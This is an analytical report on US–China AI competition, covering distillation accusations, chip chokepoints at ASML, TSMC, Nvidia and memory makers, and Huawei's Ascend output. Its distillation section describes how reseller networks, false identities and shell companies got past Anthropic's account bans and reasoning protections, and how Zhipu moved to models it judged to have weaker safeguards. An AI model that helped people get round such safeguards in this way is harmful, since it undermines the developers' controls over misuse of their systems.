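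In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went much further. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development, "not merely a supplement". It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data.

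The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but those would also fall outside the stated period. DeepSeek reports that it ran its reinforcement learning on a Qwen model and that the model developed advanced reasoning strategies. That Qwen model came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning. This doesn't rule out copying in V3 or R1, but it means copying isn't needed to explain the method's success.

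The case of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, is just as unsettled. *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. According to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The September advisory repeats the accusation. In its report that month, Anthropic said the campaigns it had attributed since February targeted its Opus models. The only attempt to distill Fable it described was by Zhipu, which gave up.

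The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it published its article in February. In June, Alibaba had not answered the state-owned Global Times, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reported that Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory.

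China's commerce ministry has answered in their place, calling the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The charge of double standards has some merit. Authors and publishers have accused American developers of training on their work without permission, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used output from an earlier Kimi model as early training data. These examples answer the moral complaint, but they have no bearing on whether the distillation campaigns took place.

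### Guarding the interface

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. These buyers go through resellers, which open accounts under false identities and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic now looks for the company behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one at a time, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. Anthropic says several companies found ways around its protections for the reasoning.

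An effective safeguard on one model doesn't solve the problem if distillers can switch to another. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Anthropic's restrictions spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

Blocking accounts does not affect conversations that have already taken place. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling business through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. These conversations may come from ordinary users with ordinary problems, so a detector would find little suspicious in their requests.

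Stricter controls also burden honest customers. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. The September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A paying customer flagged by mistake would get deliberately worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

### What the student still needs

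Hwang and Anderljung favoured chips as the point of control because data and algorithms spread easily. Distillation gets around control of chips by turning the results of compute into data. A developer spends billions of dollars on chips to train a teacher model, and a customer with an ordinary account can then copy part of the model's capability through its text outputs, without any chip crossing a border. Compute thresholds have the same gap because they count the operations used to train the student model but not those used to train its teacher. New York's provision on distilled models would have closed part of this gap, but the state dropped the provision a month after Anthropic's first report.

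Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because copying on a large scale also takes advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* likewise recommends that the government address the link between distillation and export controls. The argument is only partly right, because the teacher model's developer owns or rents the chips that generate its answers, so the copier doesn't have to supply that compute. Training on the answers also takes fairly little compute. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, fine-tuning a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to pre-train V3. A limit on chips tight enough to prevent that fine-tuning would also have prevented V3's pre-training.

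Chips matter more for the rest of the work. The student's developer has to pre-train a large model or find one with published weights. The experiments with small models also suggest that reinforcement learning after distillation brings gains that copying alone does not, and serving the finished model to customers takes chips too. Distillation saves most on reasoning training, which had been the fastest-growing part of the leading developers' training compute. It therefore lets a company do more with the chips it has, but a company with very few chips would still end up with only a small model that is good at particular tasks.

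The student also depends on a teacher that someone has trained at full cost and offered for sale. *DeepSeek-R1* calls distillation economical and effective but says that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. An American developer could protect its best models by keeping them off the market, but it would lose the sales that help pay for the next training run.

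## TSMC, ASML and Nvidia: did the chokepoints last?

Developers need many advanced chips to train a leading model rather than copy someone else's. CSET's 2020 plan relied on a few firms in allied countries controlling the essential steps in making those chips. The three most important are ASML, in the Netherlands, which builds the lithography machines; TSMC, which makes the chips; and Nvidia, which designs the best-selling ones. All three have grown enormously since 2020. ASML and TSMC still have hardly any competition at the newest nodes, but several of Nvidia's largest customers now use chips that Nvidia didn't design.

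### ASML and the difficulty of EUV

ASML was the only maker of EUV machines in 2020 and still was in 2026, according to Kwang and Lee's *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* It sold 31 in 2020, according to its annual report. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) lists 44 standard EUV machines for 2025 and about 65 planned for 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, 17 machines brought in €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each.

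DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines sharpen the image with a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it can print finer patterns in fewer steps, but it is very hard to produce and direct. ASML's machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a 200,000-degree Celsius plasma that gives off the light. Glass and air absorb EUV, so the machines direct it with mirrors in a vacuum. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections.

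The source must therefore be powerful and the mirrors nearly perfect, but tin from the plasma can dirty the mirrors at any time. The German company Carl Zeiss takes months to make them. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but its EUV machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), ASML's main advantage is getting all the parts of its machine to work together. The machine has to line up each layer of a chip with the one below while correcting for flickering light, warming mirrors and a moving wafer. A chip factory also needs equipment that ASML doesn't make. The masks that carry EUV patterns are made with electron-beam writers, and the leading suppliers of these are IMS, owned by Intel, and Japan's NuFlare. *Innovation under Pressure* finds no public sign of a Chinese supplier that can match them. A country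 that copied ASML's machine exactly would still have to work out how to make the masks and light-sensitive coatings and how to inspect for defects.

### China's prototype

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. Two people familiar with the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

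ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The team bought parts of older ASML machines on secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies to hide the buyer. According to American Affairs, such parts could help with moving wafers, damping vibration and controlling the machine, but not with the optics, because DUV machines use lenses and EUV machines use mirrors. American Affairs also questions some of the more dramatic details in the Reuters report. It says that industry observers had seen no independent proof of the light source, but that the source very probably works.

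More claims followed in the autumn of 2026. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a light source with a claimed output of 15 watts and 90 percent domestic components. Mass production was still three to five years away, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). In November another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million for its own light source. Its founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips and develop coatings, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026).

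Langdao's claimed 15 watts of EUV light is plausible, though the company showed its source switched off. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* describes a 1,000-watt laser that turns just over 2 percent of its energy into EUV light, which would give about 20 watts. But Langdao apparently measured its 15 watts at the plasma, before the light passes through any optics. ASML measures the light that reaches the entrance to the rest of the machine, where it already had 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. The true gap is therefore more than seventeenfold.

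Experts disagree about how long the rest will take. Those interviewed for Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought the announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who has an interest in reassuring investors, called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "still pretty low" (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*, 2026). According to American Affairs, a working machine could arrive before 2030, partly because AI-enabled design tools, the experience of former ASML engineers and growing Chinese research in optics and materials might speed up the work. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters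 that China isn't starting from zero, since commercial EUV already exists.

If China took as long as ASML did to get from a prototype to commercial chips, it would finish in 2043, though it will probably be faster. But even the official target of 2028 is for working chips, which could mean a few wafers in a laboratory, and CSET's ten-year forecast runs only to 2030. The prototype gives more reason to doubt that the chokepoint will last through the 2030s than to think it has already gone.

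The chokepoint in older lithography is less secure. China has reportedly begun making its own immersion DUV machines (Chen, 2026, *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools*). SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was testing one early in the year, probably for 28-nanometre chips. Ahn said that China had announced a DUV machine years before and that he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. If the new machines prove reliable, export controls on DUV equipment will become much less effective, although China would still lack EUV machines.

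### TSMC pulls further ahead

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In the second quarter of 2022, its share of foundry revenue was 36.9 percentage points above that of Samsung, its nearest rival, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Kim's *2Q Foundry Market Share... TSMC 'Decreases' Samsung 'Increases'*. By the first quarter of 2026, the lead had grown to 65.5 points, with TSMC at 72 percent (TrendForce, 2026) and Samsung at 6.5 percent (Focus Taiwan). Counterpoint, another research firm, puts the shares at 73 and 7 percent for the second quarter of 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Q2 Foundry Market Grows 29%* (2026).

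These market shares cover every kind of chip, from simple power controllers to AI processors, so they are only a rough guide to who can make the most advanced ones. SMIC's share in the second quarter of 2026 was close to Samsung's, at 5.4 percent to 5.9, but Samsung has EUV machines and SMIC has none. TSMC's position is stronger at the newest nodes than its overall share suggests. It already made 92 percent of the most advanced American-designed chips in 2022, according to the Stimson Center.

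Competitors can buy the same machines as TSMC, but not its experience in using them. Epoch AI explains that yield falls exponentially as chips get larger, because defects are spread evenly over the wafer. The simplest formula is:

Yield = e<sup>−A × D</sup>

A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A large AI chip might measure 8 square centimetres, close to the maximum that a lithography machine can print at once. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of these chips work. With 0.2, only 20 percent do, and each working chip costs more than twice as much. (These defect rates are illustrative, and firms can sell some flawed chips with the bad parts switched off.) Engineers reduce D by fixing hundreds of small problems over many months of production, so the foundry with the most orders for large chips gets the most practice.

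Samsung shows how hard it is to catch up without that practice. Its foundry took in $3.16 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *2Q25 foundry revenue surges 14.6%* (2025), and $3.26 billion a year later, during an AI boom. The yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process is still its main problem, according to Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share*. It has won one large AI customer. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract that Elon Musk said was for Tesla's next AI chip.

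Intel uses its advanced factories mostly to make its own processors, and its manufacturing division reported an operating loss of $13.4 billion for 2024. Intel was early to adopt "High-NA" EUV, ASML's newest generation of machines, and plans to use it in production from 2028. Samsung plans to do the same that year, and TSMC by 2030 or 2031. If Intel or Samsung succeeded, TSMC would have a competitor, but all three would still depend on ASML's machines.

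Success for Samsung or Intel would do little for China, since both are based in countries on the American side of the controls. Concentration mattered in the early papers mainly as a way to exclude someone, and two or three allied foundries could refuse an order almost as effectively as one.

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the mounting of processors and memory on a shared base, which received much less attention in 2020. Lithography machines limit a single chip to about 8.5 square centimetres, so designers who want more computing power have to combine several. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large processor dies and eight stacks of memory. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to increase its largest packages from 5.5 times the single-chip limit in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. A faulty assembly can waste every chip in the package, so the firm with the best yields has a large cost advantage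 here too.

### Nvidia's rivals use the same factory

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $115.2 billion two years later, according to its filings. Epoch AI estimates that the company sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will sell 5.9 million in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from software. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming graphics chips, in 2006, and researchers have since written a great deal of code for it. A customer who switches to another chip has to adapt that code and often gets less out of the hardware at first. Nvidia also sells the links between chips. Its NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs so closely that programmers can treat them almost as a single processor.

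Neither advantage protects Nvidia much against its largest customers. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on hardware can easily afford engineers to rewrite its software for a new chip, though a university laboratory can't. Google has used its own TPUs for years and can link 9,216 of the 2025 version, Ironwood, in one system. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

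| Designer and chip | Scale | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin | 5.9 million chips expected in 2026 | TSMC |
| Google, TPU | Up to 1 million for Anthropic, agreed in October 2025 | TSMC |
| Amazon, Trainium2 | Nearly 500,000 in a cluster for Anthropic, October 2025 | TSMC |
| AMD, Instinct | Over $5 billion of sales in 2024; 6 gigawatts for OpenAI, agreed in October 2025 | TSMC |
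| Tesla, AI6 | $16.5 billion contract, July 2025 | Samsung |

The units in the table differ because the companies disclose different figures. An Ironwood chip has a little over twice the rated speed of an H100, so a million of them would equal about 2.3 million H100e. That is a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026, and it comes from a single contract. Google also uses TPUs for its own models. AMD is much further behind. Its AI chip sales in 2024 were about 4 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over nearly the same twelve months.

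Nvidia's hold on chip design is loosening, at least among the biggest buyers. TSMC loses almost no business as a result, because an order that moves from Nvidia to Google or AMD usually ends up in the same factories. A teardown found that even Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC. For governments, this moves the best point of control from the designer to the foundry. Officials who want a safety or tracking feature built into every AI chip can no longer rely on an agreement with Nvidia alone, but they can still learn who is ordering advanced chips by asking TSMC.

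### The chokepoint that few people mentioned

Three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the frontier: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of the stacks work. At 95 percent per layer, only 54 percent do.

The founding texts gave little weight to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSET concentrated on processor factories and their equipment, and Anderljung discussed the concentrated supply chain only in general terms. The American rules of October 2022 restricted AI chips with their memory attached but did not specifically restrict HBM sold separately. Washington added that control in December 2024. Until then, Chinese firms could buy HBM legally, and Huawei stockpiled it from Samsung.

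By 2026, Epoch AI considered HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips. CXMT, the only mainland Chinese company with a well-documented route to making HBM in quantity, has had no access to new American equipment since January 2025. American Affairs expects CXMT's 2026 output to be mostly HBM2 and HBM2E, which are older generations, with a small amount of HBM3. The early writers were right that a few chokepoints would give the United States and its allies leverage over China, but they had hardly discussed HBM, which became one of the most effective. Controlling HBM earlier would probably have had a bigger effect, since Huawei would have had no stockpile to draw on.

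### Moving fabrication to Arizona

Depending on TSMC has also meant depending on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or war could stop the supply of advanced chips to everyone, including the countries that use that supply as leverage. In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona. By March 2025 it had raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre.

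TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production on a 4-nanometre process at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer made there. At that point the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has said that Arizona will eventually hold about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below, which would leave most of that capacity in Taiwan even after the project is finished.

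TSMC's Arizona factories make a total loss of supply less likely, but they don't make the industry less concentrated, because the same company runs them with ASML's machines and much of its engineering knowledge still comes from Taiwan. They do give the US government more authority over production. It can regulate a factory in Phoenix directly, but to regulate one in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, it needs Taiwan's cooperation or a rule that covers foreign factories because they use American technology.

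### What market share leaves out

A firm with 100 percent of a market is a useful chokepoint only if its government wants to restrict sales and the firm complies. Both conditions held for ASML's EUV machines. Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018, the Dutch government refused to let ASML export the machines to China, and none went there. The United States had some leverage of its own, because ASML develops its light sources at a San Diego company it bought in 2013.

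Governments agreed much less about DUV. ASML held most of that market too, but the allies kept allowing it to sell many DUV machines to China, which still accounted for 23 percent of its equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware expects ASML's sales to China to reach about €9 billion for the year. SMIC makes its most advanced chips on ASML's DUV machines, pushing them well beyond their intended use. ASML's share of the lithography market would have been just as impressive if the Dutch government had blocked all those sales, so it doesn't show how tightly governments restricted exports.

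Compliance can fail even where governments agree. From 2020, TSMC was barred from making advanced chips for Huawei, yet it made large numbers of Huawei's processors for an intermediary. TSMC had the market power to refuse the order, but apparently didn't know the chips were for Huawei.

American Affairs argues that the chokepoint strategy has already failed, because the 2022 controls gave Chinese factories a reason to buy domestic equipment they had previously avoided. It expects that by 2028 every new factory in China will be able to operate with half its tools made domestically. This is strong evidence that the controls encouraged Chinese toolmakers, as Hwang and Anderljung had feared, but weaker evidence that the chokepoints have gone, since the other half includes the machines that are hardest to replace.

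Washington and ASML are now having the same argument over the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. ASML's finance chief said in October 2026 that the bill would push China to build its own tools. ASML would lose sales if the bill passed, but the warning is hard to dismiss because China has just started to manufacture immersion DUV machines.

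## Huawei's chips: how far China replaced foreign supply

SMIC also uses its DUV machines to make the newest of Huawei's Ascend chips, the best-selling Chinese AI chips. Huawei's output grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, but part of that growth came from foreign parts bought before the United States restricted them.

### Estimating Huawei's output

Huawei doesn't publish production records, so Epoch AI uses memory supply to estimate how many chips Huawei can build. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, then assigns that memory to the chips that can use it.

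The 910C was Huawei's leading chip in 2025. The 950PR, which followed in 2026, has the same amount of memory but half the memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can supply data to the processor. Huawei designed it mainly for "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt. The 950DT has the same processor as the 950PR but faster memory, which makes it better for training and for "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer.

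The table shows Epoch's estimates for 2026. The last column converts each count to H100 equivalents, at about half an H100 per 950 chip and four-fifths per 910C, which has more silicon.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
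| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100e, and Huawei's output is 3.8 percent of that. The gap is 26-fold because Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip has 6.6 times the rated speed. Huawei would reach 15 percent of Nvidia's output if it made as many of its present chips as Nvidia makes, or 25 percent if it still made 1.5 million chips but they were as fast as Nvidia's.

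Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's total reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch calls its figure for smuggled memory highly speculative, but doubling it would add only 40,000 H100e. The 950PR figure adds more uncertainty because its 750,000 units come from a reported shipment plan. If Huawei shipped half that many, its total would fall to about 3 percent of Nvidia's.

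Shipment data offer a partial check on the 1.5 million figure. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship over 60 percent more in the second half than in the first. That is plausible, since *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) expected full-scale 950PR shipments to begin only in the second half.

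### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

The 910C has two dies, each a single piece of silicon. The teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C reportedly also found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown can't show how many 910Cs had foreign parts, but Huawei's purchases suggest that most could have had them.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips needed roughly 2 million dies. The TSMC dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip shipped in both years, though SMIC made some of the dies used.

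Huawei stockpiled memory too. The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, but didn't require full compliance until December 31, and Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in between. By Patel and colleagues' count, China acquired 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

The increase from about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026 therefore overstates how much Chinese industry could produce on its own. In the table, chips with foreign memory account for a third of the units and 43 percent of the compute, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The chips with Chinese HBM provide compute equal to only half a percent of Nvidia's.

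The 950PR probably reduced Huawei's dependence on foreign memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought slower memory was unsuitable for serving leading models at large scale. Huawei then designed the 950PR for the part of that work where slower memory does the least harm. Including the 950PR, about 57 percent of Huawei's compute for 2026 uses memory that is probably Chinese.

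Epoch inferred the type of memory from its low bandwidth and a purported photograph of the chip, so the identification is only probable. Huawei says the memory is HBM of its own design, developed with CXMT. Shan and Patel also describe the memory of the 950PR they tested as HBM in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026).

### SMIC without EUV

SMIC makes the 950 on a 7-nanometre-class process called N+3. Without EUV, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several DUV exposures, which slows production and allows more errors. N+3 fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise the density by only about 20 percent. Epoch expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density through 2030.

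Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this first on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't expect to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans stacked AI chips for 2028, made with a much denser manufacturing process.

SMIC's yields are clearly lower than TSMC's, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Huawei seems to have designed the 950 with low yields in mind, since it cut the area of each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400. Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same defect rate, 18 percent of 910C-sized dies would work, compared with 35 percent of 950-sized dies. A wafer would therefore provide more than three times as many working dies at the 950's size, though each would be 40 percent smaller. Shan and Patel found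 many variants of the 950 and think Huawei combines weaker dies and memory in lower-grade models, which also reduces waste.

Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC.

Even so, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have plenty of capacity for Ascend dies. They conservatively estimated its advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 by the end of 2026. Less than a tenth of that would be enough for more than a million dies, and all of it could produce tens of millions a year. If they are right, the lack of EUV limits the quality of China's chips far more than their number.

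### Memory after the stockpile

Without foreign memory, Huawei's output depends on how quickly CXMT can make HBM. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Huawei has to share that supply with other Chinese chip designers.

In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers. Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of HBM should rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Nvidia's lead in total compute over what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM would therefore shrink only from about 200-fold to 100-fold.

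That forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, so it probably understates how much Huawei can make alone. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese memory makers expand much faster and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Larger systems and an earlier Ascend 960

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's rack holds 72 chips. The Huawei system performs about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, but Tom's Hardware says it uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Huawei had installed more than 1,000 such systems by September 2026, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

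The next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, but not all at the same speed. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, so data going to a distant chip may have to wait for shared links. Developers get good results only if their software keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Epoch thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but says the company hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge them.

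Connecting chips makes them more useful for a large job, but it doesn't add to China's total supply. A thousand CloudMatrix systems take 384,000 chips from the same limited stock. The systems may not be wholly Chinese, since Patel and colleagues believe Huawei gets some of the network switches from TSMC through shell companies.

In September Huawei also announced that the Ascend 960 would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei has split the chip into two parts, and the new date applies to the training version. Epoch expected Nvidia's lead in rated speed per chip to reach 17.5-fold in 2027, based on comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. If the 960 doubles the 950's speed as promised, the lead will be about half that.

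But an earlier launch may not add much compute. Epoch expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process, so most of the extra speed has to come from more silicon in each chip. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up.

Production of Huawei's 950DT chip lagged behind its launch. Huawei had planned to release the chip in the fourth quarter of 2026 but offered it on its cloud service in August. By December, some recent buyers faced waits until the second half of 2027, according to *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. Huawei was still testing the large 950DT systems meant for training.

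### Does Huawei outsell Nvidia in China?

Nvidia shipped more AI chips in China than Huawei in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34 percent of the total, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent. These figures conflict with a claim that year by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that his company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

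Huawei was catching up quickly, though. Its shipments had nearly doubled in a year while Nvidia's had fallen by 44 percent. Huawei, Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together already sold more chips in China than Nvidia. These are numbers of chips, so they don't show who supplied more compute.

Based on orders already received, Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. That averages $8,000 per chip across 1.5 million chips, while Epoch puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. Huawei can therefore supply a large share of chips while receiving a much smaller share of spending.

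### What rated speed leaves out

H100e figures leave out the time chips spend waiting for data, which depends partly on software. Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

This hurts Huawei most in training, where all the chips in a cluster have to exchange updates continually. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, trains models eight to ten times as fast as a 910C or 950DT, although it is rated at only about five times the 950DT's speed. If that loss applied to Huawei's whole output, which is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's compute, that output would be equivalent to about 2 percent of Nvidia's in training.

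Decoding depends more on memory bandwidth, and a 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's GB200. In December 2026 DeepSeek released performance data for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that a 950DT, which has 17 percent of the GB200's rated speed, now produces about 30 percent as many tokens at the same response speed. In prefill, where arithmetic matters more, it runs at a third of a Blackwell chip's speed.

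The gap also depends on how busy the chips are. According to 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an Ascend chip trailed its Nvidia counterpart by 7 percent with eight users and by 64 percent with 256. The data came from DeepSeek, which had worked hard to make its model run well on Ascend, so other developers may do worse. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that the software behind these results already serves large numbers of DeepSeek's users.

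Epoch also compares output by memory bandwidth. On that measure, the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM equal 1.4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. Extending the calculation to all 1.5 million Ascends gives about 5.6 percent, which is higher than the 3.8 percent given by the usual measure but still a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model, according to Fortune (2026). Huawei made a narrower claim, that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips, but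 Reuters could not learn how the official knew.

DeepSeek's technical report says the company verified its method of dividing the model's experts among chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). A developer would need to do that to serve the model on either kind of chip, so it is little evidence of which chips DeepSeek used for training.

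DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in a leaked conversation that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham thinks these could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers. He finds no proof that DeepSeek used the Huawei chips for V4's pre-training.

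DeepSeek had reason to be cautious about training on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch, it tried to train an earlier model, R2, on them and went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. Tom's Hardware reports that a Huawei-led team has since claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's models on Ascend 910Cs, updating every weight. That was a separate project, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek trained V4. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for some of the later work.

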